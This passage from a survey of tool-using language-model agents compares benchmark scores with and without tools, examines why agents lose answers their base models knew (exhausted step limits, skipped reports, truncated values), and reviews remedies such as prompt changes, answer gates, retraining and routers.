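|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.1% | 52.2% | 57.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 54.0% | 51.6% | 57.3% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.8% | 49.3% | 54.2% | 56.3% |

A plain Python interpreter lowered every model's score in every subject, by 1.7 to 7.0 points, while the merged library raised every score, by 1.5 to 11.6 points. *ToolLibGen* concludes that tools help only when they contain useful knowledge or methods. The comparison supports this well, because an interpreter can run any function in the library if the model can write it, so the library's contribution is the choice of method.

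The separate functions were less reliable because the model often received the wrong one. For a question about an unfair die, the search returned a related function that did not help, while the merged library returned a general function for binomial probabilities, which apply to repeated trials with two outcomes. With separate functions, GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower than with chain of thought in medicine, as did Qwen3-8B in mathematics.

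The library's benefit may come more from GPT-5's knowledge than from tool use. GPT-5 is stronger than the three models that used its functions, and those models might have done just as well if given the same methods in written notes. The experiment did not test this.

The gains were larger on the questions from which GPT-5 had built the tools. GPT-4.1, for example, rose from 55.8% to 75.9% in science. But GPT-5 had worked from solutions to those questions, and the researchers had picked the science and medicine ones because chain of thought had failed on them in an earlier run. These gains are therefore weak evidence of how much the library would help with a typical new question.

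### Fit between tool and task

*Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* reaches a similar conclusion about scientific work. It introduces Corral, a benchmark that initially covered molecular dynamics, machine learning, catalysis and spectroscopy. Success depended heavily on how well the tools fitted the task, and much less on whether the scaffold was a ReAct loop or used structured tool calls. A more sophisticated scaffold could not make up for poorly fitting tools. A scaffold could also add work without much benefit when the model already knew enough.

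The study measured the fit between a tool and a task by embedding similarity. Software converts two texts into lists of numbers, which are closer together when the texts have similar meanings. This shows whether the tool and the task concern the same subject, but not whether the tool can do what the task requires. Paturi and colleagues' tools would probably score well, since each matched the topic of its questions, but none could answer the easy ones. A tool can therefore have a high similarity score and still be useless or even harmful.

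Ríos-García and colleagues later expanded Corral to eight areas. In their analysis, the task environment and its scope accounted for 30.1% of the explained variation in success, second only to the model's reasoning ability. The scaffold accounted for 1.5%, which agrees with the earlier finding about scaffolds, and the level of detail in the tool descriptions accounted for 0.1%. Because each environment has its own tools, the 30.1% combines how well the tools fit with how hard the tasks are.

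### Effects by type of question

The effect of a tool depends on what the model is missing. In the table, "points" are percentage points.

| Type of question | Usual effect of tools | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of familiar facts | No benefit, and sometimes a large loss | Paturi and colleagues: six models fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when an unneeded tool was available |
| Exam reasoning | Often a loss with general tools, a gain with tools that supply a method | Yu and colleagues: GPT-4o fell from 80.5% to 71.0% on MMLU-Chemistry. *ToolLibGen*: a loss of 1.7 to 7.0 points with Python alone, a gain of 1.5 to 11.6 with the library |
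| Long arithmetic | A large gain on bare calculations, usually a loss on word problems | Wu and colleagues: six of seven models gained 19 to 99 points on large-digit multiplication, but six of seven lost 2 to 24 on GSM-Hard |
| Recent or obscure facts | Usually a gain, but misleading results can reverse it | Wu and colleagues: six open models gained 25 to 48 points on BFCL. Pham and colleagues: DeepSeek-R1 fell from 22.4% to 11.0% on questions chosen to produce misleading results |
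| Specialised computation | A large gain when the tool fits the task | Yu and colleagues: GPT-4o rose from 0% to 70% at converting chemical structures to names |

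## Do stronger models still lose answers when given tools?

Many of the largest losses so far came from small or older models. If agents lose answers because weak models handle tools badly, the losses should shrink as models improve. We can check this with the July 2026 water-chemistry benchmark by Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, which compares six newer models with and without the same tool.

The tool is PHREEQC, a program that calculates what happens to minerals, gases and acids dissolved in water. A typical question asks for the pH after adding a given amount of acid, with four options. The agent has to write an input file, run the simulator, find the right number in the output and write the letter of its answer to a file. The agent has at most 24 steps, and a missing answer counts as wrong.

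The simulator's reports can exceed 800,000 characters, so the researchers delivered them in two ways. In one, the agent received a list of the report's sections and opened the ones it wanted. In the other, called inline, the software cut the report to 100,000 characters and pasted it into the agent's context.

| Model | No tools, direct answer | No tools, chain of thought | Simulator, section list | Simulator, inline report |
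|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 38.0% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 43.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 35.0% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.5% | 40.5% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

With the section list, five of the six models scored 15 to 41.5 points above their better no-tool run. The sixth, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a small and fast model, scored 17 points below its better no-tool run.

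### An agent that ran out of steps

Gemini rarely gave a wrong answer. With the section list, it submitted a readable answer to only 50 of the 200 questions, and 47 of those were correct. On 117 questions it used all 24 steps without submitting anything, and on another 32 the software could not read its answer.

Opening the report section by section used up Gemini's available steps. It read files a median of nine times per question with the section list and twice with the inline report. With the inline report, it ran out of steps on 57 questions instead of 117, and its score doubled to 47.0%. Its accuracy on the answers it submitted hardly changed, at 92%.

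Part of the shortfall came from a rule that answers had to be written to a file. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, examined Gemini's runs on 158 of the questions. In 30 of them, the model stated its answer in a chat message but didn't write it to the file. It wrote 44 correct answers to the file, for a score of 28%. If the chat answers were as accurate as those in the file, counting them would raise the score to about 46%, above the 41% it achieved without tools.

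Gemini could also have answered from memory before its steps ran out. Doing so on all 117 unanswered questions, with the 38.5% accuracy it had without tools, would have given it about 45 more correct answers and a score of 46%. But the prompt discouraged this, much as ChemCrow's instructions did. It told agents to base their answers on the simulator's output, "not memory", and not to guess, and it did not mention the 24-step limit.

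### Did the agents lose answers they knew?

The other five agents scored well above their base models but still missed some questions that the models had answered correctly without tools. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues counted these against the direct answers, using the section list:

| Model | Kept | Lost | Gained | Retention | Overall score with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 | 14 | 97 | 83.3% | 83.5% |
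| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 10 | 104 | 86.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 19 | 110 | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 24 | 77 | 56.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46 | 32 | 62 | 59.0% | 54.0% |

They conclude that the weaker agents fail on questions the model could already answer without tools. That would be true only if the model knew the answers rather than guessed them.

The last two columns help check whether the no-tool successes were luck. If they all were, retention would be about the same as the agent's overall score, because a question the model guessed correctly is no easier for the agent than any other. Retention would be clearly higher if the model knew the answers and could use that knowledge with the simulator available.

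For Opus, retention and overall score differ by 0.2 points. Retention is only 2 to 5 points higher than the overall score for Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1, but almost 8 points lower for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 solved 65% of the questions it had previously got right and 75% of those it had got wrong. That gap is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

Retention would also match the overall score if the models knew some answers but, as instructed, didn't use that knowledge once they had the simulator. The match is therefore consistent with luck but does not prove it. Questions without answer options provide more direct evidence. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 answered just 1.4% of 145 such questions correctly without tools, or 2.8% with chain of thought, compared with 59.3% with the simulator. Nearly all of its 54 original successes must have depended on having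 options to choose from, so there was little knowledge for the simulator to displace.

The models' letter choices also suggest guessing. Without tools, GPT-5.4 answered B on 109 of the 200 questions, although B was correct on only 47. It was correct on 51% of the questions whose answer was B and 8% of those whose answer was A. Sonnet showed a similar bias toward C.

Opus is harder to explain this way, since 42% is well above the 25% expected from guessing. Suppose it knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest:

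k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.42

This gives *k* = 0.23, or about 45 questions, roughly half of its 84 successes. Some of those 45 may reflect skill at ruling out options rather than knowledge of the answer. The researchers have not published a test of Opus without options, so its 14 lost answers could include a few it knew.

Defects in the questions may account for other losses. When Zhang, Chundur and colleagues reran all 200 questions through the simulator, they could verify only 158 of the answer keys. Of the other 42 questions, one had a plainly incorrect key, 17 depended on values that changed with the simulator's numerical settings, and nine had missing units. On such questions, a model without tools can match the key by a lucky guess, and the same model with tools can miss it after running a sensible simulation. Sonnet scored 91.8% on the verified questions, and its scores imply that 19 of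 its 32 errors were on the 42 unverified ones.

The stronger agents retained more answers, but mainly because they were better at running the simulator and so got more questions of every kind right. These counts do not show that any of the five models lost a substantial amount of knowledge.

### Right results that did not reach the answer

The Claude models and GPT-5.4 did about equally well with either way of delivering the report, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse with the section list. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues attributed this to trouble finding the right section, but the follow-up shows that the agents often never opened the report.

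An agent can have the simulator write chosen values to a second file, which has more digits than the report. In one case, the options for a pH were 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. The report had the correct value, 2.751, but GPT-5.1 skipped it and read 2.75065 from the second file. It then cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750.

Zhang, Chundur and colleagues call it evidence substitution when an agent leaves the tool's main output unopened and answers from a file it created itself. They compared all available runs on the 158 verified questions. Opus is missing from the table because the logs of most of its runs are unavailable.

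| Model | Change in score, section list instead of inline | Runs that skipped the report | Chose the truncated value when it matched a wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.5 | 10.5% | 1 of 35 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.2 | 41.8% | 15 of 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7.9 | 60.3% | 26 of 35 |
| GPT-5.1 | −11.3 | 53.0% | 19 of 27 |

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could re-run all 11,007 simulations the agents had requested. For each question with a numerical answer, they checked whether the agent had computed the correct value, seen it, and chosen it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the correct value about as often with either form of delivery. They were less likely to see it with the section list, and less likely to choose it when they did see it.

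GPT-5.4 made the same mistakes, but with the section list it also computed the correct value more often. These gains roughly offset the losses, so the mistakes are not visible in its unchanged total.

The drop for GPT-5.2 is not statistically significant after a correction for testing five models, but a more controlled experiment confirmed it. The researchers stopped GPT-5.2 just after its first successful simulation on each of 131 questions, then had it continue from that point with either the inline report or the section list. Over three repeats, it averaged 71.2% with the inline report and 61.8% with the list. The simulation was identical in both cases, so the 9.4-point difference came from how the agent received the result.

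Telling agents to round correctly did not help. They still skipped the report about half the time and chose the truncated value in most cases where it matched a wrong option. When agents were told instead to take the answer from the report, they chose the correct value about 99% of the time they saw it. With this instruction, GPT-5.2 returned to its inline score, and GPT-5.4 rose to 81.6%, about 8 points above its average with either form of delivery. GPT-5.1 also improved but stayed about 5 points below its inline score.

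These three agents scored above their base models even at their worst, so this is not fallback failure. But the results show that fairly strong models can answer wrongly even when the right result is available to them, and that one instruction can prevent many of those errors. The GPT models ran without a reasoning-effort setting and the Claude models without extended thinking, so the problem may be smaller when models reason at length before answering.

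### The laboratories' own scores

AI companies sometimes publish scores with and without tools for the same model, most often on Humanity's Last Exam. The exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, written to be hard even for specialists. The scores below for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. The others come from a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' documents. Anthropic's Mythos models are versions of its Fable models with fewer safeguards.

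| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Every model gained, though the models that did best without tools generally gained least. Having less room to improve only partly explains this. GPT-5.5's gain equals 18% of the points it was missing without tools, and Fable 5.1's equals only 10%.

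Fable 5.1's gain of 4.1 points is about 100 questions, but the totals do not show how many answers it lost along the way.

Search can also inflate the scores with tools, because people discuss the exam's questions online and an agent may find the answers. Anthropic blocks sites known to host these discussions. It also has another model check every transcript for signs that the agent found an answer on such a site, and marks confirmed cases wrong. But a blocklist can cover only sites that someone has identified, so the true gain from tools could be smaller than 4.1 points.

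On tests that involve images, the gains are much larger and don't come from search. Chartography has 100 tasks about reading specialised charts, for which the model can use a cropping tool and a computing environment to analyse the image. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without these tools and 86.2% with them. On BenchCAD, where the model writes code to reproduce a mechanical part from pictures, Fable 5.1's score rose from 0.437 without tools to 0.843 with them, out of 1. Ma and colleagues had found that a similar crop-and-zoom tool lowered the score of Qwen2.5-VL, an older and smaller model.

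On two text-heavy tests, models scored nearly the same with and without tools. On 49 research-level mathematics problems, each attempted four times, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools and 93.9% with them, a difference of five attempts out of 196. On GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks based on professional documents, Fable 5.1 met 85.4% of the grading criteria without tools and 85.1% with them.

The GDP.pdf result is the only drop among these pairs, and at 0.3 points it is too small to be evidence that tools hurt. Published scores for the same model can differ by more than that. Anthropic has reported two scores for Fable 5.1 without tools on Chartography, 42.6% in the system card and 44.8% in *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later model. Fable 5 and Opus 5 both scored higher on GDP.pdf with tools, by 4.4 and 2.1 points respectively.

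Product announcements often give only the score with tools. The page for Fable 5.2 lists 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 57.2%. Neither page gives the same model's score without tools. Fable 5.2's page also compares the model with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on other tests, but leaves Gemini's entry for this exam blank.

The choice of tests also limits this evidence. Companies mostly publish paired scores for hard tests where tools are likely to help. None of the tests above combines easy questions with an irrelevant tool, the setting in which Paturi and colleagues found the largest losses.

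### How much does strength predict?

In the PHREEQC results, the strongest agents had the highest retention and the weakest scored below its base model. But the two agents with the highest retention ran on Claude models, so the effect of model strength is hard to separate from the effect of each company's training. GPT-5.4 was much better than GPT-5.1 at running the simulator, yet it skipped the report in two-fifths of its runs, four times as often as Sonnet.

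Other results point more clearly to training. The small GPT-OSS 20B lost almost no answers when an unneeded tool was available, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a third of them. Within the same model family, larger models deferred more to a flawed classifier. GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in Wu and colleagues' study, but its score on short factual questions fell when it had to search.

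The scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 on 50 of their questions, and it scored 80% in their own scaffold and 60% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made coding agent. Half of its 20 errors in Claude Code were missing answers, six because it reached a 20-turn limit and four because it ran out of time. Strong models can therefore lose answers by running out of steps too. GPT-5.4 scored 86% in Codex, OpenAI's ready-made agent, and 72% in the researchers' scaffold, although it also had a higher reasoning setting in Codex.

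Even one of the strongest models of 2026 can score much lower in one scaffold than in another. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a scaffold that carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its reasoning between requests. This compares two scaffolds rather than an agent with its base model, but the 37-point gap is far larger than any gain from tools on Humanity's Last Exam.

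Strength also changes how many losses an agent can afford. Let *b* be the base model's score, *g* the share of its wrong answers that a tool corrects, and *l* the share of its right answers that the agent loses. Then

change in score = g × (1 − b) − l × b

A stronger model may handle tools more reliably and still fall below its own no-tool score, because it has fewer wrong answers for the tools to correct. Suppose tools correct half of a model's wrong answers. GPT-5.5 scores 41.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, so it could lose up to 71% of its right answers before its score with tools fell below that. A model that scores 96% without tools could lose only about 2%.

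GPQA would be a good benchmark for testing whether stronger models still lose answers when given tools. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0% on its 198-question Diamond set, though OpenAI gives a single score rather than one with tools and one without. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic considers the test saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Those high scores make it more useful for checking whether an agent keeps the answers its base model already gets right.

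## What brings an agent back to its base model's score?

Researchers have tried to fix fallback failure by changing the prompt, making the agent check its work, retraining the model, and deciding in advance whether the agent should call a tool. Each remedy should be judged against the model's no-tool score, because an agent can improve a great deal and still score below its base model. In the ChemToolAgent study, adding five worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap between the GPT-4o agent and its base model on one chemistry exam from 9.5 points to 3.3.

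### Telling the model that tools are optional

The simplest remedy targets answer suppression. Paturi and colleagues added four sentences to the system prompt, telling the model that tools are optional and that having them "does not limit your general knowledge". They instructed it to use a tool only when the question requires one, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge instead of refusing.

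| Model | Easy questions, no tool | Easy questions, unneeded tool | Same, with the instruction | Questions that need the tool | Same, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 64.4% | 78.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 93.8% | 98.6% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 86.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 95.2% | 84.6% | 79.8% |
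| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 83.6% | 35.0% | 87.2% |

With the instruction, the average score on the easy questions rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss. No model reached its no-tool score. GPT-OSS 20B came within three questions of it, but Flash-Lite was still 35 points short. Grok had no loss to recover, and it answered 12 fewer questions correctly with the instruction.

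The instruction worked less well for two models, Flash and Pro, when they had used the tool earlier in the conversation. Flash scored 85.6% and Pro 88.8%, which is 8.2 and 4.6 points lower than without the earlier call. These drops are more than four and two standard errors respectively, so an earlier call probably makes both models withhold more answers, although its effect without the instruction was too small to separate from chance.

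On questions that need the tool, four of the six models did worse with the instruction. GPT-OSS 20B called the tool on 72.4% of these questions, down from 94.4%. Its score fell by only 4.8 points, perhaps because a model can answer some of them, such as unit conversions, without it. Pro lost 8.6 points even though it called the tool about as often as before, so the instruction must have affected more than the decision to call.

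Llama's score on these questions rose from 35.0% to 87.2%. The questions were within the tool's scope, and Llama called the tool on nearly all of them with or without the instruction, so the gain must have come from what it did after the call, not from correcting a misreading of the scope. Without the instruction, Llama may have kept writing function calls after it got the result, and the instruction may have stopped this by allowing it to answer directly. If so, some of its gain on the easy questions could have the same cause.

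### Checking the answer before the agent submits it

Agents with a calculator often stopped before finishing the sum. After their experiments with the no-op tool, Zhang and colleagues designed a remedy called G-STEP, a small neural network that acts as a gate. When the agent tries to submit an answer, the gate either accepts it or makes the agent continue.

To train the gate, they had each model answer the same questions as an agent and by plain reasoning. They then labelled each of the agent's answers by these rules:

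- If the agent was right, accept the answer.
- If the agent was wrong but plain reasoning was right, continue.
- If both were wrong and the agent had made fewer than two tool calls, continue.
- If both were wrong after two or more calls, accept the answer, since further steps would probably not help.

The gate takes as input 120 numbers describing the agent's progress, including how many steps it has left and the wording of its reasoning and last tool result. If the gate assigns the "continue" label a probability of at least 5%, a low threshold, the agent must make at least one more tool call before answering. In a second version, the agent also writes a critique of its calculation before that call.

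Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on questions that they had not used for training:

| | Agent | With gate | With gate and critique | Plain reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 50.64% | 69.12% | 74.88% | 82.64% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 73.28% | 77.04% | 77.44% | 91.20% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 73.18% | 74.97% | 74.53% | 76.87% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 83.02% | 82.90% | 82.10% | 84.15% |
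| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 86.37% | 85.81% | 87.04% | 87.15% |

The gate helped Qwen3-4B a lot on arithmetic, but no agent reached the plain-reasoning score of its base model. With GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K, the better version recovered less than one point of a 13-point gap.

The gate's design limits what it can recover, because it learns to recognise questions that plain reasoning would have answered correctly but then sends the agent back to the tool. Removing the calculator from Qwen3-4B would have raised its score more than either version of the gate did.

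The critique added almost 6 points for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, perhaps by restoring some of the written reasoning that the agent's format had cut short. It added only 0.4 points for Qwen3-32B. A quarter of that model's errors first appeared with the function-call format, before any tool was involved, and Zhang and colleagues argue that more tool calls cannot fix them.

### Training models to make fewer calls

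Other remedies train the model to make fewer unnecessary tool calls. Zeng and colleagues tried two such methods. The first was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question to make it more likely to write the preferred one. They sampled 1,024 responses to each GSM8K training problem and built pairs in which the preferred response made few tool calls (such as none or one) and the other made many.

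The second method changes the reward in reinforcement learning. A correct answer earns 1 point minus 0.05 for each tool call, and a wrong answer earns −1. The penalty stops growing at 0.8, after 16 calls, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time without tools, one tool call increases its expected reward only if it raises that rate above about 92.3%.

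The table gives accuracy with tools, followed by the average number of tool-calling turns per problem. Other researchers had trained the ReTool-32B model to reason with Python.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before | 86.1% (2.2) | 43.3% (1.9) | 26.7% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | Preference pairs | 89.6% (1.6) | 33.3% (1.4) | 33.3% (1.5) |
| ReTool-32B | Before | 87.3% (2.5) | 50.0% (3.1) | 36.7% (3.1) |
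| ReTool-32B | Preference pairs | 94.2% (0.5) | 53.3% (1.2) | 43.3% (2.5) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward for correctness only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward with call penalty | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reward for correctness only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reward with call penalty | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

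Both methods removed many calls without a consistent loss of accuracy. The changes on AIME are hard to interpret because each year has only 30 problems, so Qwen3-8B's 10-point drop on AIME 2024 is a difference of three problems.

These scores don't show whether the trained agents match their base models, but a further analysis of preference training provides some evidence. Before this training, tools lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on problems that it solved more than about 80% of the time without them. After training, that threshold rose to about 95%. For ReTool-32B, it rose from 90% to 100%, so the loss on easy problems had essentially disappeared. Some of this improvement may be better arithmetic, though, since the training used GSM8K problems and most of the test problems also came from GSM8K.

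#### Explaining each choice

Qian and colleagues trained five open models to imitate examples that explain when to use a tool. Their method, SMART, starts with questions that combine something models usually know with something they usually don't, such as a stable fact and a recent one. GPT-4o divides each question into steps and labels each step as needing a tool or not, using the original dataset's answers as a guide. It then carries out the steps and justifies each choice.

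On 400 competition mathematics problems, the models scored as follows, with the average number of calls in brackets:

| Model | No tools | With tools, before SMART | With tools, after SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17.25% | 13.25% (3.90) | 22.75% (0.60) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.00% | 51.00% (1.93) | 54.75% (0.88) |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 47.00% | 46.00% (2.35) | 49.50% (0.82) |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 72.25% | 76.00% (1.55) | 69.75% (0.79) |
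| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.00% | 67.50% (3.53) | 72.50% (0.94) |

Four of the five models scored below their no-tool scores before training and above them afterwards. The fifth, Mistral-Small, did the opposite. Most of these differences are 7 to 15 problems out of 400, so chance could explain any one of them.

The comparison also favours SMART, because the no-tool scores come from models without the extra training. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 50.6% without tools and 59.0% after SMART training. But it scored 58.7% when Qian and colleagues trained it to reason without tools, so nearly all of the gain over the base model could have come from additional training in mathematics.

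SMART reduced repeated calls more reliably than it taught models to work without tools. After training, Llama 3.1 8B made fewer than half as many calls on the competition problems, but its overuse rate barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%. That rate does not depend on the number of calls per question. It may have stayed nearly the same because GPT-4o chose which steps needed tools, so the labels did not reflect what each trained model knew.

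Labels based on the model's own abilities did not solve the problem either. Sun and colleagues trained three models to imitate direct answers on tasks they could solve without tools and tool use on the rest. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points, but only one model made fewer calls. With 6,000 examples instead of 900, Qwen3-4B made slightly more calls than before training. Zeng and colleagues' methods may have worked better because they directly discouraged unnecessary calls, whereas imitation only showed the model good examples.

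### Deciding before the model calls a tool

A router is a separate component that decides, for each question, whether the model should use a tool. Suppose a model knows how to answer 70% of a set of questions, and gets 95% of those right without tools but 88% with them. On the other 30%, it gets 20% right without tools and 60% with them. The model would score 72.5% overall without tools and 79.6% with them. A router that allowed tools only on the second group would raise the score to 84.5%.

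| Policy | Known questions | Unknown questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 95.0% | 20.0% | 72.5% |
| Always call | 88.0% | 60.0% | 79.6% |
| Perfect router | 95.0% | 60.0% | 84.5% |
| Router that is right 80% of the time | 93.6% | 52.0% | 81.1% |

The imperfect router beats both simple policies, but it scores only 1.5 points higher than always calling the tool. It has to be right about 71% of the time to match that policy. It also scores 1.4 points below the base model on the known questions, so some fallback failure remains even though the total score is higher.

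An unnecessary tool call lowers the chance of a correct answer by 7 points, while a missed call lowers it by 40. A router that sends every unknown question and 40% of the known ones to the tool routes only 72% of questions correctly, but it scores 82.5%, higher than the router that routes 80% correctly.

#### Estimating need from hidden states

Wu and colleagues built a router of this kind by training a small neural network, called a need estimator, on each model's hidden states. The estimator uses the hidden state at the end of the question to predict whether the model would fall short without a tool. The language model itself stays unchanged.

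GSM-Hard, the word problems with very large numbers, is a good test because the calculator lowered the score of every open model there. The table shows each model's score, with the share of problems on which it used the calculator in brackets:

| Model | Never call | Model decides | Need estimator decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.66 | 0.65 (31%) | 0.67 (27%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.62 | 0.61 (63%) | 0.62 (34%) |
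| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.59 (56%) | 0.60 (38%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.59 | 0.56 (94%) | 0.59 (29%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.52 | 0.51 (5%) | 0.43 (43%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.18 | 0.02 (97%) | 0.10 (86%) |

With the estimator, four of the six models matched or slightly exceeded their no-tool scores. Three of these recovered only one or two points, but Gemma recovered three points while making less than a third as many calls.

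Mistral lost 8 points because the estimator led to more calculator calls, and Mistral uses the calculator badly. The estimator's prediction that Mistral often needs help was correct, since Mistral gets nearly half of these problems wrong by itself. The same approach worked well with web search on the Entity task. Mistral never searched there on its own, and using the estimator to trigger searches on 73% of the questions raised its score from 0.70 to 0.79.

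Whether the model needs a tool is therefore a good guide to calling one only when the tool is likely to help. If the tool in the invented example gave the right answer to only 10% of the questions the model didn't know, a router that called it on exactly those questions would score 69.5%, compared with 72.5% for never calling it.

Wu and colleagues also trained estimators to predict whether a tool call would improve the answer, but these were less reliable and brought only small gains over the models' own decisions. A hidden state can indicate whether the model knows an answer, but it contains less information about what a search will return or whether the model will use the result correctly. Adding a description of the tool did not consistently help, since a description rarely shows how well the tool will work on a particular question.

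#### Starting the model's reply

Sun and colleagues used a linear probe, which is simpler than Wu and colleagues' estimator, to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. If the probe predicted that the model needed no tool, the reply began "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Otherwise, it began "I need to use a tool for this question". The model then wrote the rest of the reply and could still do the opposite. The method adds less than a millisecond per question because the probe reads hidden states that the model has to compute anyway.

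Across six models, the method cut tool calls by 38% and lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 9.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B to a gain of 5.2 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.3 70B mostly did not follow the probe's recommendations, and it scored between 88.3% and 89.2% regardless of how readily the probe recommended a tool. Its gain must therefore have come mainly from something other than better decisions about when to call tools.

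This test measures the savings from skipping tool calls. It can't show agents returning to the no-tool score, because they already scored far above their base models, which solved 46% of the tasks on average. Skipping calls lowered accuracy on easy tasks by about one percentage point.

The method also leaves the tool descriptions in the prompt, so it may not help a model that withholds answers just because a tool is available. Wu and colleagues' software avoids this problem by returning to the no-tool prompt whenever the model is not going to call the tool.

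Sun and colleagues also tried the probe with Qwen3-4B, which used a search tool to answer six sets of factual questions. On one set, searches fell by 56% and accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%, but on another, searches fell by 6% and accuracy dropped from 44.8% to 42.0%. They chose the best setting for each question set after seeing the test results, so the benefits would probably be smaller on new questions.

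### Getting the no-tool answer as well

A router that decides too early can miss useful tools, so another approach is to get an answer without tools and use it alongside the agent's. *ReVision* (2026) does something similar for questions about images. It first compares Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, with and without tools on 11,572 questions from six benchmarks. Tools raised the average score on all six but still turned some correct answers into wrong ones. In one case, the model answered correctly from the image, then abandoned that answer because of information from a search.

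The remedy lets the agent call the same model without external tools. That model looks again at the original image and the steps so far, then returns a new analysis and a plan. Seeing the original image gives it an advantage over ChemToolAgent's AiExpert, which received only the agent's wording of the question. But the model can also read the earlier tool results, which may mislead it, so its analysis isn't equivalent to an answer produced without tools. The agent also has to decide when to call the model.

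A stricter design would run the base model separately and then choose between its answer and the agent's. In the invented example, a perfect chooser would score 90.0%, assuming the two answers are right or wrong independently within each group of questions. But models are poor at this choice. In Cheng, Pan and Amiri's test, GPT-4o chose correctly only about 58% of the time. A chooser that accurate would score 78.3% in the example, worse than always using the tool.

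Another option is to have the model answer first and use a tool only if it seems unsure. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes MARTA, a system that measures how the model's probability is spread over its possible answers. It uses the margin, which is the gap between the two most likely answers, and entropy, which is low when one answer dominates. For the capital of France, the margin was 0.95 and the entropy 0.12, so MARTA answered from memory, whereas the baseline agent ran an unnecessary search. A model that gave Paris a probability of 97.5% and one other city 2.5% would have about these values. A model confident in a misconception would have similar values, so such a system will sometimes skip a search it needed.

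Trying to answer without tools first can also save time. Qian and colleagues found that two ready-made agents took about ten times as long as GPT alone on grade-school problems. At that ratio, adding a no-tool answer to every agent run would take about 10% longer. If the system accepted the no-tool answer on 70% of questions and ran the agent only on the rest, the average time would be 60% lower than running the agent on every question.
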